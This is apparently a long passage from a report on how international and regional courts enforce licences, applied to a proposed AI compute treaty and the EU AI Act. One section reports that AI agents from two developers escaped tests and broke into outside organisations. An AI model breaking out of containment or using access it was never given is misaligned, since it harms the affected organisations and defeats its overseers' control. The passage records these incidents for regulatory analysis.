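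On 18 December 2025, in case C-448/23, the EU Court replied that national courts cannot set the limits of the Union's powers themselves (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law*, 2025). A national court with doubts about those limits must ask the EU Court for a preliminary ruling, which interprets EU law for the national court's case. The EU Court also found that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal was not an independent court, because of serious irregularities in the appointment of three of its members and its president. Wahl (2026), in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, reads the judgment as ruling out both ultra vires review and national constitutional identity as grounds for overriding EU law.

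The Tribunal answered that the EU Court's ruling rested on a false premise, the primacy of European law over Polish law (Brussels Signal's *EU's top court rules that Polish Constitutional Court is illegitimate* (2025)). Poland's new government sided with the EU Court and had dropped the country's defence of the Tribunal's rulings, according to Diritti Comparati's *What goes around comes around*. Parliament had already challenged the Tribunal's legitimacy in a March 2024 resolution (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The EU Court could therefore find Poland in breach but could not make the Tribunal accept its authority.

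The best argument for letting the EU Court decide is that states cannot have common rules if each national court decides how far those rules apply. A court in one country could free its developers from an AI limit, and other countries would then have little reason to keep the limit themselves. Governments also accepted the EU Court's role when they joined the EU, and they can leave if they no longer accept it.

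National judges can reply that an international body's powers are not really limited if only its own court can enforce the limits. *Top Polish lawyer warns EU court seizes power over Constitutional Tribunal* (Brussels Signal, 2025) makes this argument, accusing the EU Court of claiming "final authority" over matters that Poland never transferred. If judges later extend a treaty, they do so without the consent of the voters and parliaments that approved it.

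The EU Court takes its authority from the treaties and national courts take theirs from their constitutions, so neither side can refute the other's argument without rejecting its premise. The German court at least asked the EU Court first, and says it will intervene only when an EU body has clearly and seriously exceeded its powers. That is a reasonable safeguard if courts use it rarely. The Polish Tribunal's claim was weaker because it protected changes to the judiciary that threatened the independence of Polish courts, and the Tribunal's own membership was in dispute.

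### Who sets the training threshold

Governments drafting an AI treaty would have to decide how much an international body could change the treaty's limits without their further consent. In the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It*, the Executive Council can change training thresholds by majority vote, but fundamental changes to an article's purpose need the agreement of every party. Suppose the Council cut the limit from 10²⁴ operations to 10²¹, low enough to ban some university research. A member country could argue that the cut changed the article's purpose and so needed every party's agreement. Under the draft's dispute procedure, it would have to take that argument to the same Council that made the cut.

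Scher and colleagues would initially give the United States and China the only seats on the council, with a veto each, so either could block a permanent change without going to court. Arcadia would have no vote, and any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations on its territory would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The training article lets either inspector withhold approval and sets no limit on the reasons, so a court would have little basis for finding that an inspector had exceeded their authority.

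Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of experts that would decide when to relax the limits. Governments might weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently from the experts, or accept a different level of risk, and they would see the council as a constraint on their sovereignty. Finke suggests that the council could instead judge whether researchers had solved specific problems that the governments had chosen in advance.

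A treaty could also set upper and lower limits and let the body choose a threshold between them. A court could then check in a day whether the body had stayed within its powers. The body should publish its reasons, since the German judges objected above all to the lack of a documented assessment. But the range would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If the threshold started at 10²⁴ operations and could fall no lower than 10²³, the body could keep up with that trend for only about two years before governments had to agree on a new range.

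### Who classifies a model as military

Neither draft treaty exempts the armed forces in its article on training runs, but governments would probably demand an exemption. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, for example, does not apply to national defence.

If the exemption covered any model that a government "considers" necessary for its security, the limit would bind only governments that wanted to obey it. But the United States and China would almost certainly refuse to join if judges could decide whether a country needed a particular military model. A more acceptable clause would let governments judge their own military needs while a tribunal checked a few facts. The government would have to declare the model military before training began and restrict it to the armed forces. The exemption would end if a company later sold the model to the public.

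This would prevent a government from protecting a commercial model by giving a copy to its army. It would not deal with a dangerous model that the army kept secret, which might be the greater risk. To cover that case, the exemption could excuse military projects from disclosing their code and data but not from the limit on computing power. Inspectors could then measure how much computing power a data centre used without learning what the model was for. Governments might still refuse, because that figure could reveal the size of a military programme.

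### Who hears the objections

Under the draft in *If Anyone Builds It*, an Executive Council hears disputes. It could act quickly, but a state that accused it of exceeding its powers would be asking it to judge itself. The aviation treaties offer a better arrangement, in which the political council decides first and the losing state can appeal to the International Court of Justice. In the Qatari case, however, just establishing that the aviation Council could hear the complaint took from October 2017 to July 2020.

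An AI treaty could keep the body's order in force during an appeal and give the judges a few weeks to rule on jurisdiction. Arcadia would then bear the cost of waiting, so the body should have to compensate the developer if the order turned out to exceed its powers. After *Kadi*, the developer would also need its own hearing, at least in Europe. After *MOX Plant*, the treaty would also have to specify which disputes between EU members must go to the EU Court.

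A government that lost a case could still leave the treaty. The draft in *If Anyone Builds It* lets a state withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Finke recommends four months, roughly the fastest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The shorter notice would also let a government that had lost a case start the forbidden training run within half a year. If a treaty had no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would let a state leave only if the parties had intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw.

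Even when a treaty has a clear withdrawal clause, someone must decide whether a withdrawal is valid. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that only one day of the three-month notice period remained. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, whereas the commentary in *If Anyone Builds It* treats North Korea as having left. The treaty has no court to settle the matter, and North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

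## The European Union: when a higher authority decides

EU member states have accepted more outside control over their permits than states usually accept from an international organisation. A national regulator must apply EU law even when it conflicts with a national statute, and for some activities an EU institution makes the licensing decision itself. The EU's rules on AI models, which the European Commission began to enforce in August 2026, depend on the same legal system.

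### How national judges came to enforce EU law

In 1960 the Dutch transport company Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical from West Germany, and customs officers charged a duty of 8 per cent, up from 3. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community, the Union's predecessor, forbade members to raise duties on trade with each other. The company complained to a Dutch tribunal, which asked the EU Court whether a private company could rely on the treaty in a national court. The Dutch, Belgian and German governments argued that it could not.

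In *Van Gend en Loos* (1963), the European Court of Justice held that people could invoke the EEC Treaty in their own country's courts, because it gave rights to individuals as well as duties to states. Lawyers call this direct effect. The rule must be clear, unconditional and not dependent on further legislation, much like the treaty provisions that Dutch courts apply directly.

Direct effect would have meant little if a parliament could cancel it with a later statute, as Congress can cancel a treaty's effect in American courts. The EU Court dealt with this in *Costa v ENEL* (1964). Flaminio Costa, a lawyer in Milan, owned shares in an electricity company that Italy had nationalised. He refused to pay a small bill from the new state company, ENEL, and argued that the nationalisation broke the treaty. The Italian government replied that an Italian judge had to apply the Italian statute. The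 EU Court held that European law prevails over conflicting national law, whichever came first, because common rules would otherwise differ between countries. The judges derived this principle, called primacy, from the treaty's purpose and structure, and the treaties still mention it only in an attached declaration.

Under Italian constitutional law, however, only the Constitutional Court could set a statute aside. Simmenthal, an importer of French beef, sought a refund of the fees it had paid for health checks at the border, which an Italian statute required and European law forbade. In *Simmenthal* (1978), the EU Court told every national judge, however junior, to disregard any statute that conflicted with European law, without waiting for parliament or a constitutional court to act. In 1989, in a case about a rejected bid to renovate a football stadium in Milan, it extended the duty to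 administrative authorities, which include officials who issue licences.

The tribunal in *Van Gend en Loos* had used a procedure called a reference for a preliminary ruling. Any national court can pause a case and ask the EU Court what EU law means or whether an EU measure is valid, and a court of last resort must generally do so. The national judge, not the EU Court, then decides the dispute by applying the answer, which also binds other national courts facing a similar issue, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/17* (2018) explains in a note. A junior judge can therefore get a ruling that her own country's higher courts must follow. A government that wants to ignore the ruling has to defy its own judges, which is politically harder than ignoring a court in another country. The procedure's weakness is that an answer usually takes well over a year.

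Both developers and opponents of a licence can use this system. In 1988 the British Parliament restricted registration to fishing vessels with mainly British owners. Spanish-controlled companies lost access to British fishing quotas and sued in the *Factortame* case. English judges had no power to suspend an Act of Parliament, but in June 1990 the EU Court ruled that they must be able to protect rights under European law until the final judgment. Within weeks the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, suspended the nationality rules. It could do so because Parliament had given European law this force in a 1972 statute. Britain later paid the owners about £55 million.

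Delena Wells, who lived beside an old English quarry, challenged the permission for its owners to start digging again. The authorities had approved new conditions for the work without the environmental assessment that an EU directive required. In 2004 the EU Court held that she could rely on the directive even though doing so would harm the owners. The authorities had to remedy the omission, for example by revoking or suspending the permission. If EU law required safety tests before a training run, an opponent could use the same argument against a licence granted without them, provided that national law allowed the opponent to sue.

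### Bank licences: the Union decides

Since November 2014, opening a bank in the euro area has required a licence from the European Central Bank. The applicant applies to the national regulator, which rejects the application if it fails the conditions in national law. Otherwise the regulator sends a draft approval to the ECB, which has ten working days to object and can extend that period once. The ECB can also withdraw a licence, on its own initiative or on a proposal from the national regulator. In November 2018 it withdrew the licence of Malta's Pilatus Bank, months after American police had arrested the bank's chairman.

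National courts cannot review even the national part of such a procedure. Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, held about 30 per cent of the financial group Mediolanum through his company Fininvest. After his conviction for tax fraud, Italian regulators decided that he no longer met the reputation requirement and had to sell most of the stake. Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, annulled their decision in March 2016. Mediolanum had meanwhile merged into its own bank, and the regulators treated the stake in that bank as a new acquisition that needed approval. The Bank of Italy proposed refusing approval, and the ECB opposed the acquisition in October 2016.

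Berlusconi asked the Council of State to declare the Bank of Italy's proposal void, arguing that it defied the March judgment. The Council of State asked the EU Court who could review the proposal. The Court ruled in December 2018 that national courts review a national authority's act if it binds the EU institution, but that only the EU's courts can review the procedure if the EU institution alone makes the final decision. In that case national courts cannot review even the national steps that led to the decision, because two sets of courts might reach different conclusions about it. The Council of State therefore could not enforce its own final judgment against the Bank of Italy. The case concerned a stake in a bank, but the reasoning should also apply to bank licences, because the ECB makes the final decision on both.

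On 19 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the ECB's decision for an error of law, as Baldari (2024) reported. By then almost eight years had passed since the refusal, and Berlusconi had died in 2023. An international AI body that issued licences itself would need its own court, as the ECB does. If national judges gave up their power of review and no other court took it over, a developer could not challenge a mistaken refusal anywhere.

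### The Turów mine: the state licenses under Union rules

National authorities issue most permits in the European Union, including those for mines, factories and power stations, but they must follow EU law. In March 2020 Poland extended the permit for the Turów lignite mine, near the Czech and German borders, by six years without an environmental impact assessment. The Czech Republic feared the mine would drain the groundwater that nearby villages used, and sued Poland in February 2021.

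On 21 May the Vice-President of the EU Court ordered Poland to stop mining immediately, until the Court ruled on the case. Poland refused, saying the order would shut the power station beside the mine and endanger the country's electricity supply. The Czech government asked for a penalty of €5 million a day, and on 20 September the Vice-President set it at €500,000 a day.

The two governments settled on 3 February 2022. Poland agreed to pay €45 million in compensation, build an underground barrier to hold back the water and fund local environmental projects, according to Notes from Poland's *EU court rejects Poland's complaint over unpaid coal mine fines* (2024). The Czech Republic dropped the case, so the Court never ruled on the permit. On the day of the settlement, Advocate General Priit Pikamäe had proposed that the Court find a breach of EU law.

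Poland had not paid the penalty, which by then had run for 137 days, so the Commission deducted about €68.5 million from EU funds owed to Poland. Poland argued that the settlement had cancelled the debt retroactively, but the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, ruled against it in May 2024. Advocate General Juliane Kokott sided with Poland on appeal, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, but the judges did not follow her. The Court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-554/24 P* (2026) explains that a judge can lift such a penalty only for the future, and that two governments cannot remove it by agreement, because its purpose is to secure obedience to EU law in everyone's interest. If they could, a state might ignore an order and then bargain over the penalty with its neighbour.

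The Commission collected the money, but Poland never complied with the order to stop mining. Poland paid about €113.5 million in total, including the compensation. Polish authorities never suspended the permit, although EU law required them to. The EU Court can order a state to act and fine it, but it cannot cancel a national permit itself.

A smaller penalty had worked better in an earlier Polish case. In July 2017 the Court ordered Poland to stop logging in most of the Białowieża Forest, but Poland kept logging. That November the Court threatened a penalty of at least €100,000 a day, and the heavy machines soon left the forest. Poland could easily give up some timber, whereas closing Turów would have meant losing a power station. A government might likewise obey an order to delay a minor AI product, but defy an order to delay a model it considered vital to its economy or army and pay the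 penalty.

The Court has imposed larger sums when states have ignored a final judgment. The Commission must first bring a second case, and the judges can then order a lump sum, a daily penalty or both. In June 2024 the Court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for disobeying a judgment on asylum seekers. Hungary refused to pay, and the Commission deducted the money from its EU funds. A year later Hungary still had not complied.

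### Genetically modified crops: the Union authorises and states may opt out

A company that wants to sell a genetically modified seed applies once for the whole European Union. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks, and national governments vote. They usually fail to reach the required majority for or against, so the Commission decides. In the years before the *EC-Biotech* case, governments that disliked the result blocked applications or imposed bans without an adequate risk assessment.

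Since 2015, national governments have had a lawful way to refuse cultivation of a genetically modified crop. During the authorisation, a government can ask the company to exclude its territory. It can also ban the crop later for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, as long as these do not contradict the Union's risk assessment. By October 2015, 17 countries and several regions of two others had asked for exclusions, and the companies objected to none of them. Farmers in Spain continued to grow modified maize. The opt-out covers only cultivation, so countries cannot use it to block imports of modified soya for animal feed.

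A similar rule could make AI licensing more acceptable to governments that want stricter limits than their neighbours. The crop rule lets a state refuse a crop that the Union has authorised, but not permit one that it has rejected. Allowing states to permit what an international body had rejected would ruin an AI agreement, because it would create the "compute havens" that Belfield warns of.

### The AI Act's powers over models

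The AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides supervision between national authorities and the Commission (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). National authorities supervise most AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The Commission has exclusive powers over the providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 88*). A French developer of such a model therefore cannot ask a French regulator for gentler treatment. The Act has no opt-out like the one for crops, and its preamble rules out national restrictions on AI systems unless the Act expressly allows them. It is closest to the banking arrangement, with the important difference that a model can be released without the kind of approval a bank needs before it opens.

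According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. It must also assess and reduce risks such as loss of control and help with cyberattacks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. It can also ask for access to the source code, under the European Commission's *Article 92*.

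If the Commission is not satisfied, it "may request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*). It can request that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for withdrawal, only the general one that the measure is necessary and appropriate. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers there legally binding.

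A provider that does not comply with a request from the Commission risks a fine, according to the preamble (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*). The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can impose the fine without a government's help because it falls on the company, and the EU treaties make such decisions enforceable through national courts. Collecting from a company with few assets in Europe would be harder.

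The European Commission's *Article 101* also protects developers. The Commission must show a provider its preliminary findings and hear its answer before imposing a fine, and the EU Court can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. The same court can review all other Commission decisions under the Act. An appeal does not suspend a decision unless a judge orders it, so a developer could lose months of European sales before winning.

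### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Some months earlier, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

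Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the Office's first formal requests for information, sent in late August. The Office asked developers of advanced models about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. It sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

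The hardest cases concern models that escaped from tests. During the summer, OpenAI's agents, AI models that act on their own over many steps, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with the software platform RubyGems (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

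The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December but might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet fined either company or asked it to withdraw a model over these incidents.

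Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company places something on the market. The Commission told her that providers of advanced models have duties from the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Another official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

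These two statements are hard to reconcile. The Commission's best argument is that a company must assess the risks of a model it intends to sell during training, because some of those risks arise at that stage. If the EU Court accepts this, the Commission could fine a developer for careless testing before anyone in Europe could buy the model. The Commission would have a weaker case if the company never intended to sell the model, because the Act defines a provider by what it puts on the market.

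Even on the broad reading, the Act does not create a licence, because a company can sell a model without the Commission's approval and keep selling it unless the Commission acts. The Commission's officials also have to find the evidence against a model themselves. The Union's legal system does not prevent a rule requiring advance approval for AI, since the Union already has such a rule for many new medicines. The Commission authorises those medicines for all member states after scientific experts have reviewed the company's trials.

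Withdrawal is a limited substitute. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is using another, much as Japan replaced one whaling programme with the next. Providers of models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Like any ban on sales, withdrawal leaves an American company free to train and use the model at home.

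### National security

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. If someone later uses such a system for civilian purposes, the Act applies to that use. A product sold to both the army and the public falls under the Act from the start. The exclusion refers to AI systems and not to general-purpose models, so it is unclear whether the Act applies to a model that a company supplies only to an army. A government would probably rely on a more general clause that preserves member states' powers over national security.

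The Union could not have removed this exclusion without amending its founding treaties, which leave national security as the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Every government would have to agree to the amendment. But the EU Court decides what those words cover. In October 2020 it held that EU law applied to French and Belgian rules requiring telephone and internet companies to keep customers' data, although the governments had invoked national security. A government that ordered a commercial developer to ignore the AI Act might lose in court for the same reason. The Commission would still have no authority over a model that an army built and used itself.

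### Which of these conditions a global body would lack

A single treaty could give a global AI body the same wording as EU law, but not courts that treat that wording as binding. Judges in every EU country have applied EU law for decades, even against their own governments. The US Supreme Court refused in *Medellín* to treat an international judgment as binding domestic law, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to overrule the internet regulator. Even in Europe, France's highest administrative court did not put European law above later French statutes until 1989, 25 years after *Costa*, and some constitutional courts still claim final authority.

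The EU Court also has jurisdiction over every member from the day it joins. The Czech Republic did not need Poland's consent to sue over Turów, and the Commission can bring a case when other governments prefer not to. Globally, the United States and China would have to accept a court's jurisdiction in advance, and both have usually avoided doing so for disputes that involve their security.

Money may be the next most important difference. The Commission could collect penalties from Poland because it was already due to pay Poland much larger sums. International organisations rarely owe their leading members money and depend on their contributions, so the United States could punish an AI body by withholding its share of the budget. The body could deduct penalties from a deposit that states pay when they join, but Congress would have to approve the American deposit and could refuse to replenish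 it.

EU governments accept decisions they dislike partly because membership brings them many other benefits, including open borders for their exports. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but didn't leave until January 2020, and the economic cost has discouraged others from following. A treaty covering only AI would give a government that lost a dispute much less reason to stay. It might offer access to chips or foreign models, but these matter least to the two countries with the best models.

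No EU member is as dominant as the United States or China would be in a global body. Germany has less than a fifth of the Union's population and needs at least three other states to block ordinary legislation. EU governments adopted the AI Act under this voting rule, so a country could have been outvoted and still had to obey. They accept this risk because each expects to win other votes and because the European Parliament must also approve such laws. A global council would have no directly elected parliament to do this.

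Smaller countries could reproduce more of the European system among themselves. They could make the body's licensing decisions directly applicable in their courts and create a tribunal where national judges could refer questions. That would require a statute in countries such as Britain and perhaps a constitutional amendment elsewhere. The arrangement would help against a company that moved its training runs between members to find easier rules, but it would not apply to a model trained in California or Beijing until the developer wanted to sell it in a member country, which is also roughly when the Commission's power begins.

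## How other regional courts differ

Several regional courts outside the European Union let private people challenge a government's permits, but none combines the direct effect and collectible penalties of EU law. The table compares six systems. The Inter-American system has a commission, which hears complaints first, and a court.

The figures in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the courts. Those for Europe come from the Council of Europe's *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions of the European Court* (2026). A committee of government representatives keeps a case "pending" until it is satisfied with every step, so a state may already have done most of what a pending case requires. "Leading" cases reveal a new problem in a country's law or practice, and the others repeat a known one. The figures for the Americas come from Fernando Basch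 and colleagues, who checked in 2010 whether states had carried out each separate measure that the Commission or the Court called for between 2001 and 2006.

| Court | Who may sue | Do national courts refer questions? | How orders take effect at home | Measured compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Victims of a violation, after trying the national courts; states | The highest courts of some states may ask for a non-binding opinion | The government chooses the means, and a committee of governments supervises | End of 2025, without Russia: 3,889 cases pending, 1,162 of them leading, including 526 that had been open for over five years |
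| Inter-American system | Anyone may petition the Commission; only the Commission and states may go to the Court | No | People can collect compensation through national courts; the government carries out other orders | Measures of 2001–2006: 36 per cent fully carried out, 14 per cent partly, 50 per cent not at all |
| Andean Tribunal | States, Andean institutions, affected people and companies | Yes, and courts of last resort must | National judges apply the answers; the Tribunal can authorise trade sanctions | No overall rate; a 2009 study found that patent and trademark offices generally followed its rulings |
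| Caribbean Court of Justice | States; people and companies with the Court's permission | They must, but seldom do | National courts enforce judgments like those of their own higher courts | No published rate appears to exist |
| East African Court of Justice | States and residents, the latter within two months | They must, but seldom do | National courts collect money; governments carry out other orders | No published rate appears to exist |
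| ECOWAS Court (West Africa) | Victims of a human rights violation, without trying national courts first; states | They may, but almost never do | An authority chosen by each government executes the judgment | Early 2020s: about 30 per cent of judgments enforced, according to court officials |

### The Turkish gold mine

In October 1994 Turkey's environment ministry approved a gold mine at Ovacık, near the town of Bergama, that would use cyanide to extract the gold. Residents sued in the Turkish courts. In May 1997 the Supreme Administrative Court found that cyanide could reach the groundwater and that the permit did not serve the public interest. A lower court then annulled the permit, but the provincial governor did not close the mine until February 1998.

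The prime minister asked a state research institute to assess the risks again. Its scientists reported that new safety measures had removed the risks or reduced them to acceptable levels. Based on this report, several ministries issued fresh permits without the new environmental decision that Turkish rules required, and mining began in April 2001. Turkish judges suspended some of those permits too. In March 2002 the cabinet decided that the mine should continue, but did not publish the decision. In it, the cabinet mentioned 362 jobs and said the investment would open the way for six more gold mines.

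In *Case of Taşkın and Others v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Turkey had violated the residents' rights to respect for private and family life and to a fair hearing. Governments have wide discretion over the environment, but a Turkish court had already weighed the mine's risks, so the judges examined whether the authorities had obeyed that court rather than deciding for themselves whether the mine was safe. The Court awarded each applicant €3,000 but did not order Turkey to close the mine or cancel any permit.

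Twenty years later the mine was still operating, according to the Council of Europe's *Genç and Demirgan group v. Turkey* (2024). In 2017 the European Court found again that Turkey had evaded its own courts' rulings against the mine. Turkish courts later dismissed challenges to the mine's two most recent environmental assessments. The same notes describe a starch factory that kept running after Turkish judges annulled its permits. In 2020 officials reclassified the farmland under the factory as industrial.

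The Council of Europe's *Case of Taşkın and Others against Turkey and 3 other cases* (2020) records that the committee that supervises judgments closed *Taşkın* in October 2020. The compliance statistics therefore count the case as closed, although the committee continued to examine the general problem under later cases, and its staff were still asking in 2024 what would prevent Turkish ministers from evading the next court ruling.

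The residents lost even though the law and their country's highest administrative court supported them, because ministers could issue new permits. If a court annulled a training licence, Arcadia's government could likewise issue a new one. An international judgment awarding each opponent a few thousand euros would not deter it.

### Norway's oil exploration licences

In 2016 Norway granted ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Greenpeace Nordic, Young Friends of the Earth and six of the youth group's current or former members argued that the government should first have assessed the emissions from burning the oil, including oil sold abroad. Norway's Supreme Court ruled in December 2020 that the assessment could wait until a company applied to start production.

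In *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, decided in October 2025, the European Court of Human Rights set out what a government must do before it authorises an activity that could seriously harm people through climate change. The government must carry out an adequate, timely and comprehensive environmental assessment in good faith, based on the best available science. For oil production, officials must estimate the emissions at home and abroad and check whether the project is compatible with the state's legal duties. They must also consult the public while all options are still open.

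The Court nevertheless ruled unanimously for Norway. It agreed that the assessment made before the licences were granted was incomplete. But a company that holds an exploration licence has no right to produce oil, and the government could still refuse at the production stage. The judges relied on the government's assurance that it would assess these emissions before approving production. They also relied on a recent EFTA Court opinion that national courts must undo the unlawful effects of a missing assessment. The EFTA Court interprets European market rules for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

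This was generous to Norway, whose ministry had apparently approved several production projects without assessing the emissions from burning the oil. The Court accepted that widespread use of such waivers would defeat the purpose of an assessment, but found no structural problem. *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg* (Heri and Jamali, 2025) points out that the Court also rejected claims about discrimination, climate anxiety and Indigenous rights. The judgment became final on 28 January 2026.

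A government could use the same reasoning to postpone the full safety assessment of an AI model until the developer wants to release it. Delaying the assessment makes sense for oil because most emissions come after production begins. An AI model can do harm before its release, so opponents would have to persuade the judges that training itself is the dangerous activity.

They would also need standing. The Court let the two associations sue but turned away the six individuals because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough. The Court developed its standing rule for associations specifically for climate cases and might not extend it to AI.

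### Brazil's response to the Belo Monte request

The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights can ask a government for urgent "precautionary measures" before ruling on a complaint. In November 2010 Indigenous and environmental groups asked it to act against the Belo Monte dam on Brazil's Xingu River, according to the environmental law group AIDA (2011). The Commission asked Brazil for information the following March, and Brazil answered on 17 March, according to the Brazilian government's *Informações do Estado Brasileiro* (2011).

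The Commission made its request on 1 April 2011 and informed the petitioners the same day in a letter, *Indigenous Communities of the Xingu River Basin, Pará* (2011). GfbV's *Irony presides at UN indigenous rights briefing as Brazil response to OAS* explains that the Commission asked Brazil to halt the dam's licensing until the government had properly consulted the communities. Brazil had 15 days to report what it had done.

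President Dilma Rousseff broke off relations with the Commission, Hayman (2011) reported in *Brazil Breaks Relations With Human Rights Commission Over Belo Monte Dam*. She also kept Brazil's ambassador to the Organization of American States (OAS), the Commission's parent body, in Brasília, according to MercoPress' *Brazil furious with Human Rights Commission decision cuts all relations* (2011). UPI's *Brazil hits back in anger over dam protest* (2011) reported that up to $800,000 in Brazilian contributions was at risk. It named the Inter-American Court as the target, although the Commission had made the request.

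In early June, Brazil's environmental agency approved construction. Amnesty International's *Brazil urged to suspend Belo Monte dam project* (2011) called on the government to abide by the Commission's "recommendations", a word that suggests their legal weakness. The American Convention on Human Rights makes the Court's provisional measures binding, but it does not mention precautionary measures, which the Commission bases on its own rules and statute. Brazil could therefore dispute that it had to obey them.

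On 29 July the Commission withdrew its request to suspend the licensing and instead asked Brazil to protect the communities' health and the Indigenous groups living in isolation. It said the dispute over consultation belonged in a later ruling on the complaint itself. The dam's first turbines began operating in 2016. The Due Process of Law Foundation, a human rights organisation, examines the consequences in *Urgent measures and Indigenous peoples territorial rights in the Inter American system* (2026) and finds that the Commission abandoned a well-established practice of asking states to suspend decisions that could cause irreparable harm.

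The timing suggests that Brazil's pressure worked, though the Commission also had a legal reason to retreat. The main issue in the complaint was whether Brazil had consulted the communities properly, and an emergency request was a poor way to settle it. But the communities needed an answer before construction, and the Commission's change of approach meant they would get one only after the dam was built.

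The Inter-American Court has gone further in final judgments. In 2007 it ordered Suriname to review the logging and mining concessions the government had granted on the Saramaka people's land. Until Suriname had marked out that land, it needed the Saramaka's consent to allow any activity there that could affect the land. Suriname has still not fully carried out the judgment.

### Patent offices that follow the Andean Tribunal

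Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru share one law on patents and trademarks, but each country's office decides on applications. A company that disagrees with the office can sue in a national court. That court refers questions about the shared law to the Andean Tribunal in Quito and applies the answer. When Laurence Helfer, Karen Alter and Florencia Guerzovich studied this system in 2009, the Tribunal had issued more than 1,400 rulings, about nine in ten of them on intellectual property.

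Researchers found that the Tribunal's rulings had changed how officials worked. Some offices had been deciding trademark applications with hardly any explanation. The Tribunal required them to examine each application, even if nobody objected, and to give reasons. Officials began to apply its rulings to new applications without waiting for a judge to order it, partly because a court could otherwise annul their decisions.

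The Tribunal also helped the offices resist foreign pressure. In the 1990s the United States and drug companies wanted Andean countries to allow patents on new uses of known medicines. Peru's office granted Pfizer such a patent for the active ingredient of Viagra, which the company had first studied as a heart drug. In 2001 the Tribunal held that the shared law did not allow these patents. Officials could then tell companies that they had to refuse these patents.

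Outside intellectual property, the Tribunal had much less influence. National judges seldom sent it questions about tariffs or other trade barriers, and governments often kept barriers it had ruled unlawful. Helfer, Alter and Guerzovich therefore called intellectual property an "island" of effective international law. Because the same Tribunal and governments were involved in both areas, the Tribunal's design cannot explain the difference. Intellectual property differed in having companies that sued regularly and specialised offices that wanted clear rules.

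The Andean system is the best regional example of an international court changing national licensing decisions, but it is a poor match for frontier AI. Trademark officials handle thousands of applications, and few ministers care about any one of them. An AI regulator would decide on a handful of frontier models a year, and ministers would take an interest in all of them. The Andean system might work better for routine AI decisions, such as which data centres must report their large training runs.

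### Entry to Barbados

In 2013 the Caribbean Court of Justice held that a regional decision bound Barbados even though its parliament had not enacted it. Caribbean governments had agreed in 2007 to let one another's citizens stay for up to six months. In March 2011, officials in Barbados turned away Shanique Myrie, a Jamaican, and deported her after a night in detention. The Court awarded her about US$38,000, which Barbados paid in 2014.

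By the same reasoning, a state that ignored an AI body's decision could owe compensation to a foreign developer or citizen, even if its regulator had followed national law. But paying compensation was a very small concession for Barbados.

Companies have used the Court as well. In 2009 a cement maker from Trinidad sued Guyana for suspending a regional tariff on imported cement, and the Court ordered the government to restore it. Guyana missed the deadline but restored the tariff when the company went back to court.

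### A road, a pipeline and a social network

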